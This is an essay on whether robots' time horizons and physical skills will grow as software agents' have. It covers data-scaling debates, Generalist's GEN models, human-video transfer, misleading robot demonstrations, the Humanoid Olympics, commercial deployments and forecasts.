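Some doublings of task length add more difficulty than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for models than 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent growth in time horizons more impressive, because it took place in the range where longer tasks are harder.

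The bigger doubt is whether checkable tasks resemble ordinary work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

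In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that, at a success rate of 80%, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI has found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam derived the longer horizons from a general index of model ability, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anybody. But even if the true ratio is much smaller, the 27 hours apply more to well-defined tasks than to work in general.

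### Why physical tasks may not follow the same curve

METR's January note reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models were poor at visual perception. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Both figures are out of date, as the rise in OSWorld 2.0 scores suggests. Going from two minutes to 27 hours takes nearly ten doublings, which would take just under three years at the software rate, but several features of physical work could slow that rate.

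The most obvious reason is the difficulty of physical contact. In the two household sources in Embodied Agent Arena that use pictures, the simulator handles objects for the agent when it gives a command. Astra completed 29 of those 40 tasks and Gemini 4 Argon completed 30. On the manipulation tasks, where the agent also has to grasp and place objects, every model scored below 50%. Opus 5.5 could pick up a cube, place a ball and stack cubes, but it failed to put a peg in a hole or plug in a charger. The charger has to be within 5 mm of the right position and about 11 degrees of the right angle.

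The time horizon assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder, which may not suit physical work at all. A person plugs in a charger in a few seconds, so it would count as one of the easiest tasks, even though the contact is difficult for a robot. The number of difficult contacts in a task could be a better measure than its length in minutes.

Physical results are also harder to check. A program can test a piece of code in seconds, and developers have used such checks to train models by reinforcement learning. The robot whose gripper was 2.8 mm from its target needed another measurement to detect that it had no ball. A simulator can provide that measurement exactly, but a real robot has to estimate it from camera and touch data.

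A software agent that damages a file can usually restore the previous version, so it can recover from many errors as long as it notices them. Physical mistakes are often harder to undo. DeepSeek's model lost eleven rounds by dropping the block, and a broken cup can't be repaired. In the formula for repairs, r depends on the surroundings as well as the agent, and it is likely to be lower in a kitchen than in a folder of code. The folder also serves as a memory, because its files normally stay as the agent left them and the agent can reread them at any time, but the robot's notes about the kitchen go out of date as soon as somebody moves the cup.

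Companies are still working on physical tasks that last minutes. In January 2026 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of challenges for robots, two of which, taking out a home's rubbish and frying an egg, were meant to test long tasks. Neither takes a person more than five minutes. More than seven months later, Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of the challenges. However, Skild AI said in August that its S1 model could learn tasks of up to ten minutes from one video.

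Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, told the newsletter Understanding AI that robotics companies should build skills lasting five to ten minutes and that general-purpose AI companies will solve long-term planning. The planning scores of Astra and Gemini 4 Argon give this view some support. The newsletter objects that people often change their plan because of something they learn while doing one part of it, and a planner separate from the movement model may never receive that information. In the chain with the dropped block, for example, the next useful step depended on whether the gripper was still holding anything.

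## Whether robot learning can grow as language models did

Teaching robots skills that last five or ten minutes usually requires recordings of those skills, and many roboticists doubt that anyone can collect enough. This is probably the most common objection to forecasts of an imminent breakthrough, and it persists despite heavy investment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*, reports that the founders of the warehouse-robot maker Dexory still consider physical AI "a thousand percent" behind digital AI because it lacks data.

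### The argument from data

The objection has four premises:

1. Language models became capable largely because developers trained bigger models on more data.
2. The internet supplied that data ready-made, and robots have no equivalent.
3. People have to produce robot data on purpose, which is slow and expensive.
4. A general-purpose robot needs about as much data as a language model.

If all four are true, general-purpose robots trained in this way are a long way off.

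*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) notes that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, and that Epoch AI put the total stock of good, accessible text at around 300 trillion in 2024, a thousand times as much. Any text can serve as a training example, but a robot example normally has to pair camera images with the movements somebody made at the time. Hardly anyone recorded such pairs before roboticists needed them.

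Teleoperation produces training data for robots, but every hour of data occupies both a robot and a person. The person often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes the movements clumsy. Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. As a rough check, 15 trillion tokens of text is about 11 trillion words, which would take roughly 90,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without a break. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings, which many robots and people had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, Goldberg calculates, it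 would take 100,000 years to collect as much data for a robot as ChatGPT has.

The calculation assumes that an hour of robot data is worth an hour of reading, that the rate of collection stays the same, and that only recordings with robot motor commands count. The assumption of a constant rate proved wrong within months. In November 2025, the company Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings, or 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. By September 2026, Figure's collection, Index, was growing by about 50,000 hours a day.

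| Collection | Years of recordings added per year | Time to reach 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest robot dataset in Goldberg's estimate | 1 | 100,000 years |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 59 | 1,700 years |
| Figure's Index, September 2026 | 2,100 | 48 years |

If Figure doubled its rate every year, it would reach the target in its sixth year. However, the recordings in the last two rows show people at work, so they don't count under Goldberg's third assumption. The size of the gap therefore depends mostly on whether robots can learn from recordings of people.

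The comparison also depends on the unit. According to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*, Yann LeCun has pointed out that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models. Measured in time, the child has 25,000 times less experience than Goldberg's 100,000 years. Four-year-olds can fetch a cup, so the fourth premise can't be a general law about learning, though evolution has prepared a child's body and brain for the job.

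### What a recording leaves out

More hours will not help much if the recordings omit something essential. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, made this objection in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* in September 2025. He criticises Figure and Tesla for planning to teach humanoids manual skills from video of people. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light touch, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger, and video records none of their signals.

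Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb from an anaesthetic. She fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes four times as long. She eventually lights it, so the task is possible without feeling in the fingertips. But unlike a robot trained only on video, she can still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, and she learned to use matches with all her senses working.

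Brooks also argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text partly because engineers already had good ways to record and transmit them. Speech recognisers, for example, use methods from telephone engineering that preserve what a listener needs to understand the words. Nobody has developed a comparable way to store a touch and replay it. Hand-designed processing looks less necessary than Brooks suggests, since some newer models take in image patches with almost no preparation. But even those models need the image, and most robot datasets contain no touch data.

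Force matters because a stiff robot turns a small error of position into a hard push. Suppose that a gripper behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, and that its target lies 4 mm inside the wall of a paper cup. It will squeeze with

5,000 × 0.004 = 20 newtons,

about the weight of two kilograms, and crush the cup. With a tenth of the stiffness, the same error produces only 2 newtons. Engineers have known for more than 40 years how to program this kind of softness for a particular task, such as writing on a whiteboard. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), the difficulty is to make it general. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, told the magazine that video and human demonstrations lack many of the signals needed for intelligent force control.

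We can write this limit the same way as the value of an image to a question. If F is the force a task needs and V is everything the video shows, then H(F | V) is the uncertainty about the force that remains after watching. A full cup and an empty one may look identical from the side, so H(F | V) is above zero, and more videos from the same angle will not reduce it. But the video does contain some clues, such as a cup slipping, and a robot that reacts to what it sees can correct some of its mistakes.

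Robots without a sense of touch have done better than this argument might suggest. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that her team was surprised by how much it could achieve by training models to move between positions. In the comparison with π0.7, teleoperators could usually fold a T-shirt with an unfamiliar industrial robot. Russ Tedrake of MIT concludes more generally that current hardware is "incredibly capable" when a human controls it, and that it mainly needs better control. The current that many modern motors draw also shows roughly how hard they are pushing, so a robot can sense some forces without an artificial skin.

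But Parada also thinks robots would very likely need more than position data, even if they had an internet-sized amount of it. Brooks's objection is still strong for delicate and fast work.

### Hurst's doubt and Moravec's paradox

Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, considers the idea that more training data is the answer fundamentally flawed, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. He goes further than Goldberg, who accepts that enough data will eventually produce general-purpose robots and disputes only how soon.

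Hurst's comments to Quanta Magazine suggest that he would instead have robots practise in simulation. A robot with the right kind of motor can learn how hard to push by practising a million times, without anyone showing it how. An expert's recording shows a movement that worked, while practice also shows what happens when the robot pushes too hard. Hurst therefore seems to object to demonstrations rather than to learning itself. Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics textbook, goes further. He told the magazine that the whole VLA design is "doomed to fail" because it doesn't build in physical quantities such as force and acceleration.

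These doubts draw on an old observation called Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers could do well at tasks people find hard, such as playing draughts, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. The usual explanation is that evolution has been refining perception and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, so it feels difficult, but it may be simpler to reproduce. GPT-6 Astra is a modern example, because it failed at mahjong even though it could identify which tile to pick.

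The paradox also helps explain why the internet is a poor source for learning manual skill. People write down what they have to think about. Countless recipes say to crack an egg, but very few say how hard to hold it, because cooks adjust their grip without thinking.

Moravec's observation is a reason to expect physical skill to take longer, but it doesn't set a limit. Computers were once bad at recognising objects too, and they improved greatly when researchers had enough labelled pictures. The important question is whether robots also improve predictably with more data.

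### Generalist's scaling curves

The most detailed evidence that robot learning can grow as language models did comes from Generalist, which former researchers from Google DeepMind and Boston Dynamics founded in 2024. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes experiments that varied model size and the amount of pretraining data. The data came from homes, warehouses and workplaces, and covered activities from peeling potatoes to threading bolts.

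The company trained copies of a model on different portions of the data, then fine-tuned them all on the same 16 sets of tasks. More pretraining reduced the error in predicting the next movement on every set. For a given task and a fixed amount of fine-tuning, the error followed a power law,

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the number of recorded movement sequences used in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. Suppose that α is 0.2. Doubling the data then cuts the error by 13%, and halving the error takes 2⁵ = 32 times as much data. Starting from 270,000 hours, that would be 8.6 million hours. At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would need about 16 years to collect the difference, while Figure's stated rate would supply it in less than six months if the recordings were equally useful. Predictable improvement can still be very expensive.

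The formula sets no lower limit on error, so it implies that enough data would eliminate it. This can't be right, because two people rarely make exactly the same movement. The curve for Meta's RoboJEPA includes a minimum error, and the largest RoboJEPA models are already close to it. Extrapolating Generalist's curve far beyond the data is therefore risky. Prediction error is also only a proxy for success, though Generalist found in blind tests on real robots that success rates rose with pretraining too.

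A model with one billion parameters stopped improving early, while models with six and seven billion continued to benefit from more data. Researchers had previously seen language models stall like this only at around ten million parameters, so Generalist connects the result to Moravec's paradox, the idea that movement needs more computing than reasoning does. The comparison is suggestive, but the point at which a model stalls depends on how much data it gets and how varied that data is. Seven billion parameters is also small compared with leading language models, so the result does not show that the paradox holds.

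Five months later came GEN-1, trained on more than half a million hours. The headline result is a rise in average success from 64% to 99%, with about an hour of robot data for each task. The averages match those of three tasks for which Generalist gives separate success rates, in per cent:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2 | 50 | 99 |
| Folding boxes | 13 | 81 | 99 |
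| Packing phones | 42 | 62 | 99 |
| Average | 19 | 64 | 99 |

The company chose these tasks and tested them itself, and it says that not every task it tried reached 99%. The change from the first column to the second is better evidence for pretraining, because both versions are GEN-0. GEN-1 had more data, but it also had reinforcement learning, human guidance, a better training method and changes to how the model runs, so nobody can tell how much of the 35-point rise came from the extra data.

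GEN-1 also folded 86 T-shirts and packed 1,800 blocks in a row without help. If failures are independent, these runs rule out failure rates above about 3.5% for folding and 0.17% for packing, with 95% confidence. Those limits assume that the company didn't pick the best run from several. They apply to one repeated job, and are little evidence of how the robot would handle a different job in somebody's kitchen.

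According to Generalist, none of the half-million hours of pretraining data came from robots, which is the most important detail for the data objection. People recorded the data by wearing inexpensive devices while they worked. Unlike most teleoperators, they could feel what they were handling, so their movements reflected a sense of touch even where the devices didn't record it. When GEN-1 learned to fold boxes after pretraining, it was also controlling that robot for the first time.

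### Learning from one demonstration

GEN-1.5, from August 2026, needs even less data for a new task. A person demonstrates the task once with a pair of handheld grippers, taking 3 to 12 seconds. The software puts the recording into the model's 30-second memory and fills the rest with what the robot is currently sensing. Without any change to its parameters, the model then continues the sequence by controlling the robot, much as a language model continues a pattern after seeing one example.

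Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% over ten short tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. The average rose to 83% after ten small adjustments to the model's parameters, using five minutes of data, or about 50 demonstrations. Training a robot model for a new task typically takes tens of thousands of adjustments.

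The model also changed its method when the tools changed. The company trained it on five minutes of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When it had no brush, it swept with a banana. When it had a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl. The company searched descriptions of nearly 1.9 million scenes in the pretraining data and found nothing that closely resembled this movement. Such a search can miss a similar movement described in different words, so the example is good but not conclusive evidence that the movement was new.

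The tasks and figures are again Generalist's own. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, notes that the company has not published enough for outsiders to reproduce the model. Li also reports that Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, cautioned that whether one demonstration is enough depends on how far the new task is from the pretraining data. The company's description supports this, since it compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. The ten adjustments changed the parameters by less than 0.15%.

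GEN-1.5 therefore shifts the need for data from the user to the company more than it removes it. A user may need only ten seconds of data for a new task, but only because the company has already collected an enormous amount of related experience. Independent testers could measure how much the model depends on that experience by choosing tasks that resemble it less and less. They should also run the model with an unrelated demonstration in its memory, to check whether it follows the demonstration or just does the most obvious thing with an object such as a jar.

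### Video of people

If robots can learn from recordings of people, training data can grow much faster than the supply of robots. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), from Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech, tested this with only 14 hours of human recordings. People wore a camera on the head, and sometimes on the wrists, while they repeated four tasks. Software tracked the 3D positions of 17 points on each hand and converted them to movements like those of a robot's gripper. The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5 on an equal mixture of these recordings and robot data from similar tasks.

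Each test included something that appeared only in the human recordings, such as an unfamiliar home or the rule for sorting eggs by colour. The first two rows give success rates, and the others give the percentage of objects the robot placed correctly.

| Task | Robot data only | With human recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | 32 | 71 |
| Tidying a dresser | 25 | 50 |
| Clearing a table | 53 | 63 |
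| Sorting eggs | 57 | 78 |

The gain from human recordings depended on the model's earlier training. The recordings didn't help a model with no robot pretraining, or one pretrained on only a quarter of the usual variety of scenes and tasks. They helped a good deal once the model had seen most of that variety, and even more when it had also learned from other kinds of robot. Kareer and colleagues suggest that a model with enough varied experience begins to represent human hands and robot grippers in similar ways.

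The researchers couldn't reliably tell from the video how far a hand was open while it held something, so the model learned to open and close its gripper from robot data alone. It learned from the egg recordings which carton to use, but it could already pick up an egg. This bears directly on Brooks's objection, because the experiment is strong evidence that robots can learn from people where to move and what to do, but almost no evidence that they can learn from video how hard to grip.

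Larger collections help with more complicated hands. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) reports that pretraining on 20,854 hours of human video, followed by training on a little matched human and robot data, raised the average success rate of a hand with 22 controllable joints by 54% over no pretraining. Prediction error fell by about the same amount with each doubling of the data. The video came with labels for wrist and hand movements, which ordinary internet video lacks, so the result does not resolve Goldberg's doubt about learning precise movements from YouTube's 35,000 years of footage.

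### Simulation and practice

A simulator can produce data day and night. Simulation has worked very well for walking, where a robot can practise millions of steps before it walks in the real world. Handling objects is harder to simulate, because the result depends on tiny changes in shape and friction at the point of contact. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

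Success in simulation is therefore a weak guide to performance on real robots. For example, π0.5 scored 59% in Aggarwal and Welleck's gift-box test, but it was tested in the same simulation that its demonstrations came from. Generalist's way of using a simulator may suffer less from this problem. The company recorded a demonstration in simulation and used it to prompt GEN-1.5, which then performed the task with a real robot. The simulation only has to show what the task is, because the model's knowledge of contact comes from real recordings. Generalist shows that this can work but gives no success rate.

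Data from a robot's own practice always has the right physics, and practice can make the robot better than its teachers. Generalist's GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for GEN-0. The company credits the speedup partly to learning from experience, but it also changed how the model runs. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence presented a method for making this kind of practice more efficient on precise tasks.

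Robots could in principle close Goldberg's gap quickly by collecting data as they work. Companies shipped roughly 15,000 humanoids in 2025, according to *Media Monitor*. A fleet of that size, working without stopping, would produce 100,000 years of data in less than seven years. But robots have to be useful before anyone will run so many of them all day, and they need data to become useful.

Goldberg proposes escaping this circle by starting with narrow jobs and using conventional engineering wherever learning isn't yet reliable. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. But sorting packages produces far less varied data than 22 years of housework would. Generalist and Physical Intelligence both found that variety matters, so a fleet that does one job could close the gap in hours of data without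 covering enough skills.

### Which premises survive

The third premise, that collection is slow, has weakened most. Wearable devices now let people collect most of the data without a robot, but this still takes a great deal of labour. Li reports that Ding Yan, a co-chief technology officer at the Chinese company 鹿明机器人, estimates a competitor would need about 1,000 people for most of a year to match Generalist's first 270,000 hours. At the same rate per person, 100,000 years of recordings would take more than three million people over the same period.

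The second premise is still true of public data, but Generalist and Figure have built large private collections, so a few companies may make progress that universities can't reproduce. On the first premise, the new curves suggest that scale helps robots much as it helped language models, which weakens Hurst's doubt more than Goldberg's. Hurst can reply that robots whose prediction error is falling on short tasks are still far from being able to cope with any home.

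Nobody knows whether the fourth premise is true. GEN-1 reached 99% on a few tasks with far less than 100,000 years of data, but those tasks were narrow, and no robot has yet performed a wide enough range of tasks to show how much data is needed.

Brooks's objection is somewhat weaker now that robots do more without touch than many people expected, but its central claim remains untested at scale. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same recordings, with the touch signals removed for one copy, and compare them on jobs such as striking a match. This is difficult partly because of the equipment. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, reports that some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a robot's fingertip, but none has made such sensors tough enough for heavy use.

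## From demonstrations to dependable use

Most people judge robots from videos, because nobody sells a general-purpose robot that the public can try the way they tried ChatGPT. A video shows that a robot did something once, but a touch sensor that works in the video may still break after a week of heavy use. Anyone who wants to put the robot to work also needs to know how often it succeeds, how long it takes and how much help it gets.

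### What a video can hide

The most misleading thing a demonstration can omit is teleoperation, because a person is then supplying the judgement that the robot appears to show. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a launch event, and Elon Musk promised that they would "walk among you". According to Understanding AI, it is pretty clear that people were controlling them remotely. The event still showed that the hardware was good enough to serve drinks under human control. Races have the same problem. Only 38% of the entries in Beijing's 2026 half marathon for humanoids ran autonomously, according to Scientific American (2026), and people piloted the rest. All the entries, including the autonomous ones, ran on a rehearsed course with support crews.

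Companies can also film many attempts and publish the best one. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that viewers may be seeing the only success in 100 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one good take in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A robot that fails 19 times out of 20 therefore has a 92% chance of producing a flawless video within 50 attempts.

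Even a long demonstration can come from an unreliable robot. Figure filmed a robot running its Helix 02 model as it unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher, completing 61 consecutive actions in four minutes without human intervention. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no error rates or number of attempts. If half of all attempts at the full sequence succeeded, and the actions were independent and equally hard, each action worked about 98.9% of the time. If only one attempt in 100 succeeded, the figure would be 92.7%. The best video would look the same in both cases, although only the more reliable robot might be worth having.

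Speeding up a demonstration video hides how slow the robot is, and cuts can hide its failures. The scene may also contain only what the robot has trained on. Many older demonstrations failed if somebody changed the lighting, which is why roboticists at an NVIDIA conference in March 2026 were so impressed when Generalist's robot took a phone out of its box and put it back. The company said that it had only a few days to prepare and had not trained the robot in the exhibition hall. Its chief executive, Pete Florence, told Understanding AI that new backgrounds are basically a "solved" problem for Generalist. But a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip may still fail when the backpack has buckles.

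Four facts make a demonstration much more informative:

- how many attempts the robot made, and what counted as a success
- how often a person stepped in, in the room or remotely
- how long the robot took, compared with a person
- what was new to the robot, and how much training it had for that particular task

Figure's later test in 30 rented homes supplies more of this than its dishwasher video does.

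### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, disappointed by a robot sports contest, proposed a competition in household chores. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* has five events, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. The 15 tasks include getting through a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out, making a peanut butter sandwich, peeling an orange and washing a greasy pan. Holson chose them to expose the weaknesses of robots that learn from demonstrations, such as poor control of individual fingers and a precision of only 1 to 3 cm.

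The rules required an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson took. These rules ruled out most of the tricks above, but entrants could still film several attempts and submit the best one, because a single success was enough to win a medal.

Physical Intelligence showed ten of the tasks about three and a half months later and published much of what the rules left out. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52% and average task progress of 72%. The company fine-tuned its model on each task, usually with less than nine hours of data. The sock task took 176 successful examples. Understanding AI adds that the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one and breaks nothing, a robot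 with a 52% success rate needs about 1.9 attempts per finished task, so finishing a task takes closer to 8 to 19 times as long as it takes a person.

Some reports credit Physical Intelligence with 11 tasks. They include peeling an orange, which the company didn't count because the robot used a tool, and Holson's rules forbid that. The robot also picked its key up from a table, whereas in Holson's version somebody drops a bunch of keys into its gripper.

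The most useful result comes from the comparison model, an ordinary vision-language model that Physical Intelligence fine-tuned without its robot pretraining. It completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress, so the pretraining greatly improved performance on tasks that an outsider had chosen. The entry is much weaker evidence of dependable housework, because a robot that fails to make a sandwich half the time needs someone to watch it.

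In April 2026, a Chinese company reportedly beat three of Physical Intelligence's times. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) calls the company Xingdong Era and reports that its robot peeled the orange without tools. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* gives times of 1 minute 47 seconds for the orange, 49 seconds for the lock and 1 minute 4 seconds for the sock, a task that needed only 120 training examples. Neither account gives a success rate. Holson had invited later challengers to win by being at least 25% faster than the current winner, so the contest rewards speed more than reliability.

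In January 2026, Holson published a harder list of tasks for robots, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, which includes catching a thrown egg, hammering a nail flush with the wood, putting a cover on a duvet and turning to page 67 of a paperback. To close a loophole in the first list, one task requires robots to remove a large ketchup spill and leave no residue. Commenters had complained that robots were waving a sponge around without cleaning much. Holson also stopped requiring video at normal speed, joking that getting robot companies to post it was "level impossible".

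As of early September, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the new tasks. Bed-making may be the closest to being solved. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two humanoids reset a bedroom in under two minutes and spread a comforter over the bed together. Holson's task also requires top and bottom sheets and decorative pillows, which Figure doesn't mention. The company again doesn't say how many attempts were made. At Beijing's World Humanoid Robot Games in August, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, compared with more than 20 seconds for the fastest robot a year earlier. But robots at the same event struggled to hammer nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026).

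Holson's two lists show that quick success on one set of tasks is a poor guide to how soon the next will be done. Almost all the tasks on the first list were completed in about three months, but the second list had gone unfinished for at least seven.

### High scores on familiar scenes

Simulated tests count every attempt, so the results can't be limited to the best runs. But a robot model can score well because it was trained on similar scenes. In LIBERO, a popular set of simulated household tasks, the test scenes closely resemble the training data, and by 2025 several models were succeeding in more than 90% of attempts.

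*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings in the LIBERO tests, and success rates fell as low as zero. Some models kept making the same grasping movement even after the researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that modest changes cut success from 95% to below 30%, with changes to the camera angle and the robot's starting position reducing it the most. Rewording the instructions made little difference because the models largely ignored them. A model with a high LIBERO score may therefore have learned only to repeat particular movements when it sees particular scenes.

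Newer models still have this problem. In the 2026 tests of *Colosseum V2*, π0.5 controlling two arms succeeded less than half as often when the command was paraphrased. On RoboDojo's generalisation tasks, GPT-6 Astra did much better than the specialised model DM0.5, so general models seem less brittle, but it still did far worse than the human experts.

Holson expects the same weakness in the robots that won his medals. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make them fail. He also says each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data.

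### Robots at work

Commercial trials are better evidence than staged demonstrations because the robots handle items that nobody has arranged for them. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence described trials of its π0.6 model with two robotics companies. A laundry robot it ran with Weave Robotics at Sea Breeze Cleaners worked autonomously 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). In a warehouse, a robot packed 165 items an hour.

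The 92% is a share of working time, not a success rate. The other 8% comes to 4.8 minutes of help an hour, which could be one long intervention or thirty short ones. How much this matters depends on how many robots can share a helper. If each robot needs help 8% of the time, independently of the others, then in a group of five, two or more will need help at once about 5% of the time. In a group of ten, the figure is 19%, and robots would often have to wait.

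The labour a robot saves depends on its speed as well as its autonomy. A robot working at a quarter of a person's speed does 15 minutes' worth of human work in an hour, so if it needs 4.8 minutes of help, it saves about ten minutes of labour. At a tenth of a person's speed, as in the slowest Olympic tasks, it would save about one minute. In a statement published by Physical Intelligence, one of the company's partners says that each model from π0 to π0.6 has brought a clear improvement at customers' sites. It reports higher throughput and less fatigue for the partner's remote staff, whose labour is part of the cost of the service.

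Even simple jobs can be slow. At a pharmaceutical warehouse in China, an Understanding AI reporter watched a Galbot robot take boxes off a shelf and drop them into a chute, about one every 40 seconds. Galbot said that its newer installations are twice as fast. It also has to train the robot on every new product, though this takes only five minutes. In most humanoid deployments, the company likewise picks a job that varies too much for conventional machinery but not too much for current AI. Many of these jobs involve moving rigid objects, turning packages over, packing boxes or folding clothes.

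The best financial evidence comes from Agility Robotics, which had to disclose its accounts to list on the Nasdaq. Its humanoid, Digit, moves plastic storage boxes in warehouses. The company listed on 5 November 2026 in a deal that raised about $465 million, including $201 million from a group of investors led by Foxconn (Rojas, 2026, *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*). Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026) reports revenue of $1.8 million for 2025 and an operating loss of nearly $140 million.

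Agility Robotics' revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, none of it from robot sales, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Nine facilities had committed to using its Digit robot, but its flagship customer had three robots. Agility also has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, a price of $300,000 each, which is more than its revenue for the half-year. The buyer is a related party, meaning it has ties to Agility, so the order is weaker evidence of demand than an independent customer's would be. EconoTimes' *Agility Robotics Starts Nasdaq Trading After $465 Million Raise* (2026) reports that customers will first get access to the new model, Digit 5, in 2027.

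The robots can work even though revenue is low. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) reports 65,000 hours of operation, about what 31 full-time employees work in a year. At one site in Georgia, Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes since a pilot that began in late 2023. These totals are evidence that Digit can keep doing one narrow job over a long period. To work out whether it is cheaper than a person, a buyer would also need to know how often people intervene and how many totes it moves per hour.

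Humanoid robots do less work than industry-wide sales figures suggest. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that about 20,000 were installed worldwide in 2025, but that only a few thousand are doing work. Zhou says most of the others are for entertainment.

### Forecasts and their record

The best-known forecasts about humanoids differ in what they predict as well as when.

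| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, July 2024 | Useful Optimus robots working inside Tesla in 2025, and hopefully in high production for other companies in 2026 | At the start of 2026, Tesla still described a production-ready Optimus as coming soon |
| Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, March 2025 | Humanoids in wide use in factories in less than five years | Not due until 2030 |
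| Benjie Holson, September 2025 | The hardest of the 15 chores done in 12 to 18 months | Most of the chores done in about three months |
| Rodney Brooks | No cheap humanoid that can step into people's manual jobs for decades | Too early to test |

Musk's forecast had the earliest deadline and has fared worst. News headlines collected in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* show Tesla planning to convert part of its Fremont factory to build Optimus, a year after the robots were supposed to be in use. It is too early to judge Huang's forecast. Only a few thousand humanoids are at work, so wide use by 2030 would require very fast growth, though that isn't impossible from such a small base.

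Brooks calls the belief that humanoids will soon replace manual workers "pure fantasy thinking", and notes that others expect this to happen in as little as two years. Like the people he criticises, he has a commercial interest, because his company builds wheeled warehouse robots. His forecast is also narrower than it sounds, since a robot that folds towels in a laundry with some remote help wouldn't refute it.

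Holson, by contrast, was too pessimistic. He had assumed that robots would need to sense force to spread peanut butter or turn a key, but robots with cameras on their wrists could estimate force well enough from how things bent. He has since cut his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. Robert Playter, then head of Boston Dynamics, said at the start of 2026 that robots might enter homes in five to ten years, after they had proved themselves in factories.

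### Ten years from the laboratory

Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a new technology reach a deployed robot less than ten years after its first laboratory demonstration. The delay comes from finding out how a method fails and then making failure unlikely enough for the robot to work by itself.

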